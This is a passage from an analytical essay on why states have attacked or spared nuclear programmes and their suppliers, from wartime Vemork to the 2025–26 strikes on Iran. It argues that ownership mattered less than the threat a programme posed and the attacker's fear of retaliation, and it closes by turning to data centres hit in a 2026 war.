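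How long the killings delayed Iran's programme is very uncertain. The murder of Yahya al-Mashad in 1980 did not stop Iraq's programme, and Eisenstadt notes that Iraqi scientists kept their expertise through the bombing of 1991. But Israel killed far more of Iran's specialists, and did so within a few days. Jim Lamson, a researcher quoted by WHMI, counts at least 11 weapon-related sites hit since 2024 and says that the full effect of the campaign remains unclear. Albright claims only that the killings made it more doubtful that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, which would matter a great deal to a government that could not risk a failed test.

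### A smaller threat or a stronger case for a bomb

Before June 2025 Iran was building up highly enriched uranium, resuming weapons-related research and greatly expanding its missile force. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, calls the strikes a major gamble that upended this dangerous situation. In his earlier paper he argued that even a temporary delay can be valuable because something unforeseen may happen in the meantime, as with the 1991 war in Iraq's case and the civil war in Syria's. Rubio adds that Iran, having lost much of its air defence, would now find it harder to protect a rush to a bomb.

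The opposing argument is that Iran learned from the bombing that inspection, negotiation and a programme short of a weapon do not keep it safe. Iran's parliament passed a law against cooperating with the IAEA within days of the first strikes, and the foreign minister said the United States had "betrayed diplomacy mid-negotiation". In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran might enrich to 90 per cent, supposedly for propulsion. Iran had also escalated after an earlier attack, when it began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after the blackout at Natanz.

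The threat had also grown partly because of American choices. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and accepted unusually thorough inspections. *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* (Bunn 2026) points out that Trump's withdrawal from the agreement in his first term freed Iran to make highly enriched uranium and drop the extra inspections. Those who defend the strikes as the only way to stop the stockpile growing have to explain why the agreement's limit on it, which had worked, was not worth keeping.

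Eisenstadt accepts that the strikes may help the Iranians who want a bomb. But he thinks they may equally help those who prefer to keep the option open without using it, because Israeli intelligence has penetrated the programme so deeply that Israel might detect any attempt to build a bomb and strike again. The evidence so far fits the second possibility better, since Iran has not visibly rebuilt its plants and nobody has verified a move towards a weapon. That evidence is weak, though, because the inspectors who might notice such a move are shut out, and Iraq hid a large weapons programme for years after Osirak.

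Eisenstadt also wrote, before the strikes, that if the aim was to gain time, the United States and Israel would need a plan for using it. Eighteen months after the June 2025 strikes, they had neither an agreement nor inspections. By that standard, the attacks have so far achieved little that will last.

The attackers also suffered far more harm than they had from the raids on Iraq and Syria, neither of which retaliated. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes, and Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections. Trump told reporters that he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer". His statement is consistent with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the prospect of retaliation seldom deters attackers, at least where the attacker is much stronger.

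### The same owner throughout

The Iranian state owned Natanz in both 2002 and 2025, so ownership cannot explain why the bombing began when it did. Israel and the United States attacked when Iran's nuclear programme looked more dangerous than before and attacking it looked less risky. Iran had accumulated enough 60 per cent enriched uranium for several bombs. Israel had destroyed much of the arsenal of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, in 2024, and had knocked out radars that protected Iranian nuclear sites. Eisenstadt judged in March 2025 that Iran was easier to attack than at any time in recent years.

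State ownership might still have been a background condition without which nobody would have attacked. The choice of targets within Iran is some evidence against this. The attackers repeatedly bombed sites for enrichment and weapons work but apparently spared the reactor at Bushehr, which also belongs to the state. A projectile did destroy a structure 350 metres from the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. Eisenstadt had warned that bombing the reactor could spread radioactive material across the region, and its Russian fuel was of little immediate use for a bomb. If the Americans hit Darkhovin on purpose, that would be an exception, though it came in the fifth month of a war.

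American demands were also about enrichment. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said after the strikes of June 2025 that "enrichment is the redline" and that Iran should have a programme like that of the United Arab Emirates, which has given up enrichment and reprocessing. The Emirati reactors are mostly state-owned, so Witkoff was offering to tolerate an Iranian state programme, provided it could not make bomb material.

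State custody had a clearer effect than ownership, and part of that effect was protective. Iran's government could afford to dig halls and tunnels that Israeli bombs could not reach, and the uranium in the deepest ones probably survived. But Fordow's depth also meant that Israel needed American help, which gave Netanyahu a reason to draw a stronger country into the attack.

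## Attacks on privately owned plants and suppliers

Governments owned all the main targets in Iraq, Syria and Iran. But attackers have also gone after a Norwegian fertiliser company, a German uranium refiner, Swiss and German engineering firms, and engineers working abroad on contract. In each of these cases, the attackers feared what a government would do with the target's products or skills. This suggests that state ownership was not why rivals attacked the targets in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

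### The heavy-water plant at Vemork

The reactor at Al Kibar used graphite to slow its neutrons. German physicists in the Second World War chose heavy water instead, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. According to *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), only Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork, in southern Norway, made it in quantity. The plant split water with electricity to get hydrogen for fertiliser, and heavy water was a by-product. A tonne of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water, so collecting much of it required an enormous plant and very cheap hydroelectric power.

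Norsk Hydro was a private company. French shareholders held about 64 per cent of it, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the American court that tried directors of the German chemical company IG Farben in 1948. After Germany occupied Norway in 1940, the German air ministry pressed Norsk Hydro into a joint venture with the German state and IG Farben to make light metals for aircraft. In June 1941 a shareholders' meeting voted to issue new shares. The occupiers did not let the French shareholders attend, and the French could not get the foreign currency to buy the new shares. German buyers, some of them acting for the state, took up the shares, which reduced the French to a minority. The tribunal ruled that the French had given way under the threat that Germany would seize the plants outright.

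By then the shareholders had little control over heavy-water production. German troops guarded Vemork, and the occupiers doubled the number of electrolysis cells from nine to 18, according to PBS's *Dangerous Water*. Hydro's *1943 The heroes of Telemark* says that output reached 100 kg a month by early 1942. It adds that the company's managers protested when Germany demanded more, and that the managing director was sent to a concentration camp in early 1943. The company has an interest in telling the story this way, since Norwegian authorities investigated it for collaboration after the war. Jomar Brun, who managed the heavy-water unit, helped supply London with photographs and sketches of it.

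In March 1940, a month before the German invasion, Norsk Hydro could still choose its customers, and France obtained 185 kg of heavy water from it through secret negotiations. Two years later, Britain was planning to blow up the plant that made it. Some of the company's shares had changed hands by then, but the occupation would have given Germany access to the heavy water regardless of who owned the shares.

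The Allies attacked the plant or its output four times. The details in this table come from Njølstad and colleagues, except for the weights of heavy water.

| Date | Attack | Result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1942 | British troops in two gliders | Both gliders crashed before reaching the plant | 41 soldiers and airmen |
| 28 February 1943 | Nine Norwegian commandos | More than 400 kg of heavy water destroyed; production stopped for five months | None |
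| 16 November 1943 | 173 American bombers | Heavy-water unit hardly touched, but Germany ended production | 21 Norwegians |
| 20 February 1944 | Three Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry | About 500 kg lost, most of it very dilute | 14 Norwegians and 4 German soldiers |

Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage* reports that the commando raid destroyed more than 100 gallons of heavy water, which would weigh over 400 kg. At the early 1942 production rate, Germany lost about another 500 kg during the five-month stoppage. Brun later calculated that Germany received 2.5 tonnes from Vemork and might have received twice that without the attacks. A working reactor would have needed about 5 tonnes, so the attacks may well have kept Germany from getting enough heavy water for its first reactor.

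The attacks did not prevent a German bomb, because Germany had already stopped trying to build one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that he dropped the project by the autumn of 1942, after physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. Germany continued a more modest project to build a reactor to power submarines.

The British knew none of this when they decided, in the spring of 1942, to stop production at Vemork. They knew much more about the Norwegian plant than about nuclear research in Germany, of which they knew very little, and they could think of hardly any reason besides such research for Germany to want so much heavy water. From the spring of 1943, British intelligence gradually came to believe that Germany did not expect to have a bomb in time for the war. The Allies continued the attacks anyway because they did not want to risk a German bomb. In 2007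 George W. Bush demanded better evidence than this before he would bomb Syria, but the United States was not already at war with Syria.

There is no doubt about who carried out these attacks. The commandos wore uniform so that the Germans would not take revenge on local people, and their leader, Joachim Rønneberg, later described the raid in detail.

The Allies also bombed a Norsk Hydro plant that had nothing to do with nuclear research. In 1943 they destroyed the light-metal works that the company was building with the German air force at Herøya. Hydro's *Viability since 1905* reports that 1,650 bombs were dropped and 55 people died.

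The Norwegian state became a major owner only after the war, when it confiscated the German shares. The article *A Disrupting Strategic Metal* puts the state's holding at about 47 per cent. In the late 1940s France received 7 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water, far more than Germany ever got, for a reactor it was trying to build that could make plutonium. Nobody bombed Vemork this time, though the state now owned nearly half the company, and France was an ally of the countries that had bombed the plant before.

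### Oranienburg, 15 March 1945

In the last weeks of the war, the United States bombed a uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, to keep it from the Soviet Union, then an American ally. The works belonged to the Auergesellschaft, a subsidiary of the chemical company Degussa. Unlike Norsk Hydro, the Auergesellschaft had volunteered its help. Its head of research, Nikolaus Riehl, offered the company's experience with uranium to the German army before the war began, and the army ordered pure uranium oxide.

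General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, had intelligence teams following the Allied armies across Europe. By the end of November 1944, he had concluded from papers they found in Strasbourg that Germany was far from building a bomb. But his teams had no chance of seizing the works at Oranienburg, which lay in the future Soviet zone. He therefore advised General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, to destroy the works from the air.

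On 15 March 1945, 612 bombers dropped about 1,500 tons of high explosive and nearly 180 tons of incendiaries in half an hour. Groves wrote in his memoirs that an equally heavy raid on Zossen, where the German army had its headquarters, hid the purpose of the first from both the Germans and the Russians.

Nobody disputes that American aircraft bombed Oranienburg, but for a long time the only evidence of the motive was Groves's own account. Schüttmann and Schnatz (1998), in *Ein erster Schritt zum Kalten Krieg?*, checked it against the records of the US Eighth Air Force. Those records give the town's railway yard as the target and do not list the works as one. In other respects they support Groves:

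- The Eighth Air Force had been planning a routine raid on oil plants near Leipzig when a "top priority request" arrived from the higher command. That command also chose the targets, the fuses and the direction of attack, which it normally left to the Eighth.
- One of the two aiming points lay on tracks that ran between the company's buildings.
- On one copy of the damage report, somebody had added a target code for the works by hand and underlined the sentence about them.

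This is good evidence, since Groves had no obvious reason to invent the story and the records show that somebody senior took an unusual interest in the works. Schüttmann and Schnatz also ask whether the planners used so many delayed-action bombs in order to kill the company's specialists as they cleared the rubble. That is a guess, because delayed-action bombs also slow repairs, which is reason enough to drop them.

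The raid destroyed most of the works but did little to slow the Soviet bomb programme. Soviet experts began inspecting the ruins on 21 April and shipped home the remaining uranium oxide. Riehl and his team also went to the Soviet Union, where they built a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. He recalled that the Soviet officers who took him round the ruins had exchanged knowing looks. He understood only much later that they had already realised the raid was directed against them.

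The bombing of Oranienburg hit a German company, but its motive made it a preventive attack on the Soviet programme. The timing made the attack easy, because in March the United States was already at war with Germany. From late April, it would have been bombing Soviet troops.

Less than three weeks after the raid, the company put its losses at 61 million Reichsmarks and asked the German government for 35 million to help pay for rebuilding and moving parts of the business. Owning the works gave the company a claim for compensation but did not protect them from attack, because Groves wanted them destroyed before the Soviet Union could take them over.

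### Egypt's rocket engineers, 1962–1963

The attacks on Vemork and Oranienburg were part of a world war. Two later campaigns took place when the attackers had more to lose.

In the early 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted rockets that neither the West nor the Soviet Union could withhold from him. He employed German scientists and technicians who had worked on Nazi Germany's rockets to develop new ones at a military site called Factory 333. Otto Joklik, an Austrian scientist on the project, claimed the rockets would use radioactive waste. In August 1962 the Mossad began a campaign of letter bombs and abductions against the Germans.

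The evidence that Israel was responsible for the campaign is strong, though it does not prove who sent each bomb. In March 1963 the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, demanded that the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel, resign over the campaign. Biographical accounts of Mossad officers, including Aliza Magen, later a deputy director, list it among their operations.

By the end of 1963, the attacks and diplomatic pressure had driven the Germans out of Egypt. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the bombs. The threats had a better chance of working than the killings of Iranian scientists in 2025, because the Germans were foreigners who could go home and find other work. Egypt's rocket programme was state-run, but it depended on private individuals with no particular loyalty to the state.

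### The firms that supplied Pakistan

Pakistan built its enrichment plant at Kahuta with equipment from European companies. According to a declassified US State Department telegram, these included two Swiss firms, VAT and CORA Engineering, and CORA had delivered a complete installation for feeding uranium hexafluoride into the plant. In August 1979, the United States gave the Swiss government details of CORA's work. It tried to get Switzerland and West Germany to stop such sales, but failed.

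The bombings began a few months after that effort failed. The Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, quoted by Firstpost, lists three in 1981. The first, on 20 February, hit the house of a senior CORA employee. The second, on 18 May, hit the Wälischmiller company's factory in Markdorf, in southern Germany. The third, on 6 November, hit the office of the engineer Heinz Mebus in Erlangen. According to TRT World, the bombs damaged only property. Callers speaking English or broken German then threatened other firms, and one caller cited the attack on Wälischmiller.

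The evidence of who carried out the attacks is weak. Dawn reports that police in Bern found no trace of the attackers beyond the name of an unknown "Group for Non-Proliferation in South Asia". Other untraceable groups carried out similar attacks, including one that called itself the Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution. The NZZ reports that suspicion soon fell on the Mossad, and Eastern Eye's headline, *Israeli agency ‘may have bombed German, Swiss firms that aided Pakistan nukes’*, is suitably cautious.

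Israel had a motive and had used similar methods against Egypt's engineers. It also showed it was willing to use force that year by bombing Osirak less than three weeks after the second explosion. But India had at least as much reason to fear a Pakistani bomb and was considering an air raid on Kahuta in the same decade. It is reasonable to suspect Israel, but the grounds are no stronger than they are for La Seyne.

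Whoever the bombers were, they attacked private property in two countries that were at peace. They may have chosen the suppliers partly because they were private. A frightened manager might well drop a customer if that meant losing only a contract. Pakistan's government wanted the bomb for national security and would not have given it up because of a threatening telephone call. The firms were also much easier to reach than a guarded plant in Pakistan.

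Private ownership gave opponents of the sales another option, because a company has to obey the laws of its own country. The United States could ask the Swiss and German governments to stop the exports, and if they had agreed, there would have been no need for bombings. No government had similar authority over Pakistan's. Pakistan still got what it needed and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### Companies that worked for governments

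How willingly the owners cooperated made no visible difference to the attackers. Norsk Hydro worked for Germany under duress, the Auergesellschaft had offered its services, and CORA was filling an order. Private ownership did not protect any of them once a hostile government stood to gain from their products. This is good evidence that attackers do not single out state property.

All of these firms were in effect part of a state programme, and the programme was the target. Someone who believes that ownership matters could point this out, but doing so gives up most of the ownership explanation. If a company becomes a target because a government uses its products, the use provokes the attack, and a government can use a private company's products as easily as its own.

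These cases cannot show how rivals would treat a company that worked for itself rather than for a state. The closest example is Norsk Hydro before the German invasion of Norway, when it sold heavy water as an ordinary product and France negotiated for it. This is only one case, and France had an unusual advantage because most of the company's shareholders were French.

Nuclear history is unlikely to supply a better example, since no company had a use for its own bomb. But an AI developer has strong commercial reasons to build the most capable model it can, and that model might alarm a foreign government even if no army had commissioned it. The Amazon data centres hit in the 2026 Iran war are a closer comparison, because their ordinary business was selling computing to customers.

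## Which state programmes were attacked and which were left alone

Attackers hit private companies when a hostile government stood to gain from what the companies made. Conversely, rivals left some government-owned programmes alone. Several governments planned to bomb a rival's nuclear plants but did not attack, and archives now show why in at least one case.

### What Fuhrmann and Kreps counted

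Fuhrmann and Kreps started collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed Al Kibar. They included both wartime and peacetime strikes, as well as attacks that a government seriously considered and dropped (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Their statistical study stops in 2000 and leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons.

It is harder to tell whether a state seriously considered an attack than whether it bombed a reactor. Fuhrmann's examples of serious consideration vary widely. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the 1967 crisis. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack the Y Plant, where South Africa enriched uranium. The United States did not take up the idea. Indian leaders went further and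 approved a plan of attack.

The list also depends on which documents governments have released. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, said in 1988 that White House discussions of attacking China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified papers to show that officials had drawn up plans. A researcher who believed Bundy would have left the case out. Since American archives are more open than Soviet or Chinese ones, the data probably miss more of the attacks that other governments considered.

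Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, the target's government was highly autocratic, or their foreign policies were opposed. Autocrats answer to no independent court or legislature, so outsiders expect them to be reckless. According to Fuhrmann, every strike on a country without nuclear weapons had hit a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, had considered building a bomb or built one.

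The finding about autocracy is less secure, because Britain and France were allies of the United States, one of the few countries able to destroy their programmes. Democracies have not been entirely safe either, since Egypt planned to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

Ownership is not one of the three factors, and a statistical study could hardly have tested it, because there were no private bomb programmes to compare. The British and French governments controlled their programmes as firmly as the Iraqi government controlled its own. Britain and France differed from Iraq in who controlled the government, so autocracy is not a good measure of how firmly a state controls its programme.

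In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than press reports implied. Neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, and they counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought several times. (The count must treat two later attacks on Iraq as part of the conflict that began in 1991. In 1993 American missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and in 1998 American and British forces hit a plant that held machine tools for centrifuges.)

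Israel did attack Iran, but 13 years later and only after the two countries had fired missiles at each other in 2024. That fits the finding about past conflict quite well. The US attack fits less well, though the United States was joining an attack that Israel had already begun.

The data count attacks that governments considered but abandoned together with attacks they carried out. The finding that retaliation and condemnation seldom deter attackers is therefore mostly about what leads governments to consider an attack. Learning why they abandon one requires looking at individual decisions.

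### American plans against China, 1963–1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955. Kennedy, who became US president in 1961, thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, said Kennedy would wonder aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants, since "they've only got a couple".

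Kennedy's first choice was to act with the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China and stopped helping its nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, arguing that countries without one shouted loudest.

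American officials then considered acting without him. At the end of July, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for a plan to bomb the Chinese plants with conventional weapons. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos in American aircraft. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs finished their bombing plan in December. The plan required a great many sorties, which is probably why the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

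Meanwhile, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied how much harm a Chinese bomb would do and concluded in October 1963 that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia. He thought China was very unlikely to use a bomb first unless its own territory came under serious attack, because American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. He expected the main damage to be political, as frightened neighbours moved closer to China, but thought the United States could limit it by reassuring them. After reading the study, one White House official told Bundy that there was now less reason to attack.

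In April 1964, Johnson finished a second study, on what an attack would achieve. Burr and Richelson reconstruct it from later summaries. He considered four methods:

- An American air raid would need too many sorties to destroy the plants completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not manage a raid alone, and the United States could not hide any help it gave.
- Sabotage by agents inside China was impractical because there were no such agents.
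- A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs, dropped by air, could do great damage to a plant but not destroy it.

An attack would remove the immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build their own bombs. But Johnson thought it would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Critics abroad would accuse the United States of racism, or of risking a war because it could not accept China as a major power.

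A delay of four or five years is longer than Stuxnet or the June 2025 bombing of Iran probably caused. Johnson still thought the threat was too small to justify the risks.

The Americans were also wrong about what to attack. They expected China to use plutonium and believed the reactor that would make it was at Baotou. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. Johnson described the plant there as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", but it had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964, and saboteurs who destroyed Baotou would have left it running.

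On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the possibility of attacking during a war or jointly with the Soviet Union, and Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, that a Chinese bomb would not matter against either of their countries. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. Its engineers had already assembled the device, including its core, on 19 August to check the design, so bombing China's nuclear plants in September would probably have come too late to stop the test.

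Burr and Richelson think Dobrynin's answer effectively settled the matter. The president was also weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate. Fear of retaliation played a part, but the planners had already lowered their estimate of the threat from the Chinese programme, so any risk seemed less worth taking. Nobody seems to have cared that the plants were state-owned, except because the state was Mao's.

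### The Soviet Union changes its mind

Five years after Dobrynin dismissed the danger, the Soviet Union was itself considering an attack on the Chinese plants. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China agreed to border talks in the autumn, and the Soviet Union did not attack. The Soviet leaders may have meant the threat, or may have wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

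China had nuclear weapons by 1969, so the case falls outside Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics. It is still useful to compare with 1964, because the same government owned the programme in both years. Attacking it had become more dangerous, yet the Soviet Union was more willing to consider it. The obvious difference is that China and the Soviet Union had begun shooting at each other.

### Kahuta and Yongbyon

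India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Fuhrmann reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi pursued a joint operation with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and that her son Rajiv did so in 1986–87. Indira Gandhi approved a plan for a strike but called it off at the last minute.

India feared international condemnation, and it also had nuclear installations that Pakistani officials were considering attacking. Fuhrmann thinks a raid on Kahuta would possibly, perhaps probably, have led to war. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Such an agreement suits neighbours that both have something to lose. Israel had much less reason to offer Iraq one in 1981, when it doubted Iraq would keep any promise.

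The North Korean crisis began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants. The agency asked the UN Security Council to back special inspections, and North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. South Korea had seriously considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991. In 1994 the United States came close to attacking, and its defence secretary, William Perry, later wrote that officials had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

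American officials thought a war would be too destructive, because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital. Their alternative was the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea stayed in the NPT and froze its plutonium production, and the United States and its allies promised to supply reactors less suited to making bomb material. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

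Israel bombed Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, but the United States left alone the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon on which it was modelled. Both reactors belonged to secretive dictatorships and were well suited to making plutonium. Comparing them would be almost a perfect experiment if the same country had made both decisions, but the United States also refused to bomb Al Kibar, and Israel had no comparable quarrel with North Korea. The two cases at least show that rivals can treat nearly identical state reactors very differently.

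### Attacking on suspicion

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that some nuclear programmes lead to preventive war because countries can hide what they are building. If a country could see its rival starting to build a bomb, and would certainly attack to stop it, the rival would have no reason to start, and preventive wars would never happen.

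A simplified example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose that country A loses 50 if country B gets a bomb, and that B gains 50. B loses 20 by building the bomb, and A loses 20 by launching a preventive attack, which always destroys the programme.

If A can see everything, it will attack whenever B builds, because losing 20 is better than losing 50. B would lose 20 and gain nothing by building, so it does not build, and there is no bomb and no war.

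Now suppose that A cannot see whether B is building. If A never attacked, B could safely build. If A always attacked, B would not waste money on building, and A would have no reason to attack. Neither country can settle on a predictable policy, so each keeps the other guessing. B builds with a probability of 40 per cent, because at that level A expects to lose 20 by waiting (40 per cent of 50), which is exactly what an attack costs. A holds back with a probability of 40 per cent, because at that level B expects to gain 20 from building, which is exactly what the programme costs. (The damage that B suffers in an attack makes no difference to its choice, since A attacks just as often whether or not B is building.)

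| | A attacks (60%) | A holds back (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| **B builds (40%)** | 24%: A destroys a real programme | 16%: B gets the bomb |
| **B does not build (60%)** | 36%: A attacks by mistake | 24%: no bomb and no war |

In this example, 60 per cent of A's attacks hit a country that was not building anything. If an attack cost A only 10, B would build just 20 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of the attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a country that is not arming. Their main illustration is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

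Good but imperfect intelligence can restore peace. If A detected a real programme at least 60 per cent of the time, and attacked only when it did, B could expect to gain at most 20 from building one. That would not cover the cost of the programme and the damage from an attack.

A different part of the theory explains why the United States did not attack China in 1964. The Americans were wrong about details, but they had no doubt that China was building a bomb. They held back because they thought an attack would harm them more than a Chinese bomb would. In the example, this is like raising the cost of an attack above 50, so that A never attacks and B can build openly.

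The theory fits Osirak and Iran less well. Iraq and Iran had both let inspectors in, but Israel attacked anyway because it was worried about what their governments would do later. Inspectors cannot check a decision that nobody has made yet. Debs and Monteiro's defenders could reply that a secret decision to make a weapon is also a hidden investment. That is reasonable, but it means that inspections do not remove the uncertainty that matters most to a frightened neighbour.

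The plant's ownership is not a factor in these calculations. It would affect the result only if it changed how much A could see, what drawbacks an attack would have for A, or what A stood to lose.

### How much time the attacks gained

In a separate study, *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 that were meant to delay a country's progress towards a bomb. The peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime raids were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. The American bombing of Iraq in 1991 had both problems.

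The evidence for a modest delay is weak because it comes from only two peacetime strikes, and the one on Osirak may have caused no delay.

Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that an attack may also delay a nuclear programme by discouraging foreign governments from helping it. They cite France, which refused to help Iraq's programme after the Osirak raid. Losing foreign help matters most to a country that cannot build its plants without it. Fuhrmann and Kreps did not expect this to delay Iran, which had enough engineers to rebuild what it lost.

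The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives the attacker the least justification. A government that waits for better evidence will have a stronger case, but its attack is less likely to delay the programme. The Americans could have faced this problem in September 1964. By then they had photographs of a test tower in the Chinese desert, but China already had the uranium for its first bomb.

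### The nuclear cases compared

The table lists the main nuclear sites and suppliers that rivals attacked, then programmes they seriously considered attacking but left alone. The reasons are those the attackers gave or historians have since found.

| Target | Owner | Who controlled it | Secrecy | Reason for attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1942–44 | Norsk Hydro (private) | German occupiers | Known plant | Keep heavy water from Germany | Production ended |
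| Oranienburg, 1945 | Auergesellschaft (private) | The company, working for Germany | Secret war work | Keep the works from the Soviet Union | Mostly destroyed; little delay |
| Reactor cores at La Seyne, 1979 | French manufacturer, filling an Iraqi order | The manufacturer | Open sale | None given; attacker unconfirmed | Damaged; project continued |
| Osirak, 1980 and 1981 | Iraqi state | Iraqi state, with French staff | Declared | Stop an Iraqi bomb | Destroyed in 1981; secret programme grew |
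| Pakistan's suppliers, 1981 | Private firms | The firms | Known to Western governments | Stop the sales; bombers unidentified | Property damaged; Pakistan got the bomb |
| Bushehr, from 1984 | Iranian state | Iranian state | Declared | Damage Iran's economy | Damaged |
| Iraqi sites, 1991 | Iraqi state | Iraqi state | Partly hidden | Destroy weapons plants during a war | Some damaged, some missed |
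| Zaafaraniyah, 1993 | Iraqi state | Iraqi state | Known plant | Punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors | Enrichment work cut back |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Syrian state | Syrian state | Hidden | None given until later; stop a Syrian bomb | Destroyed; no known replacement |
| Natanz (Stuxnet), from about 2007 | Iranian state | Iranian state | Declared | None admitted; delay enrichment | Perhaps some months' delay |
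| Iranian sites, 2025–26 | Iranian state | Iranian state | Mostly declared | Stop an Iranian bomb | Plants wrecked; uranium unaccounted for |
| China, 1963–64 | Chinese state | Chinese state | Hidden | Stop a Chinese bomb | Left alone; tested in 1964 |
| Dimona, 1967 | Israeli state | Israeli state | Purpose hidden | Stop an Israeli bomb | Left alone; Israel got the bomb |
| China, 1969 | Chinese state | Chinese state | Secret, but known abroad | Border conflict | Left alone |
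| Y Plant, 1970s | South African state | South African state | Not inspected | Stop a nuclear test | Left alone; South Africa built bombs, then gave them up |
| Kahuta, 1982–87 | Pakistani state | Pakistani state | Not inspected | Stop a Pakistani bomb | Left alone; tested in 1998 |
| Yongbyon, 1994 | North Korean state | North Korean state | Declared, with inspections in dispute | Stop a North Korean bomb | Left alone; tested in 2006 |

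Governments owned the target in 13 of these 17 cases. Rivals attacked in seven of the 13 and held back in six, so knowing that a state owned a programme would not have helped anyone predict whether rivals would attack it. The list omits state programmes that nobody is known to have come close to attacking, such as Britain's.

All four private targets in the table were attacked, but the table includes them only for that reason, so it does not show that private ownership is more dangerous than state ownership. Historians have searched for attacks on state programmes that governments planned and dropped, but nobody has counted the many private firms that supplied nuclear programmes and came to no harm.

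Government use varies almost as little as government ownership across the cases in the table, because even the private targets were tied to a government's programme. The table therefore cannot show how much danger government use adds.

Secrecy does not distinguish the attacked programmes from those left alone either. Israel bombed a declared reactor in Iraq and a hidden one in Syria, while the United States left alone a hidden programme in China and a largely declared one in North Korea.

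The clearest difference between the programmes that were attacked and those left alone is how strongly the state could retaliate. China, Pakistan and North Korea could all have answered a raid with a serious war. Iraq in 1981 was already fighting Iran, and Syria in 2007 was much weaker than Israel. Iran had lost much of its protection before June 2025, although it later did its attackers more harm than they seem to have expected. This suggests that the threat of retaliation deters more than Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics imply, at least once a government is deciding whether to launch a raid. The evidence is thin, however, because there were other reasons why rivals might have spared each of the six programmes they left alone. China had a sceptical planner in the State Department, North Korea could offer a deal, and the Soviet Union could not get American help against South Africa.

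## Data centres bombed in the 2026 Iran war

Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in the first days of March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran. The data centres were commercial and served banks, delivery companies and other customers, though the American military was also a customer of Amazon. In the nuclear cases, the private firms that attackers hit were all helping a government's programme. On 6 April an air strike hit the computing centre of a public university in Tehran, which allows a rough comparison between private and public computing facilities in the same war.

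### The first strikes on Amazon

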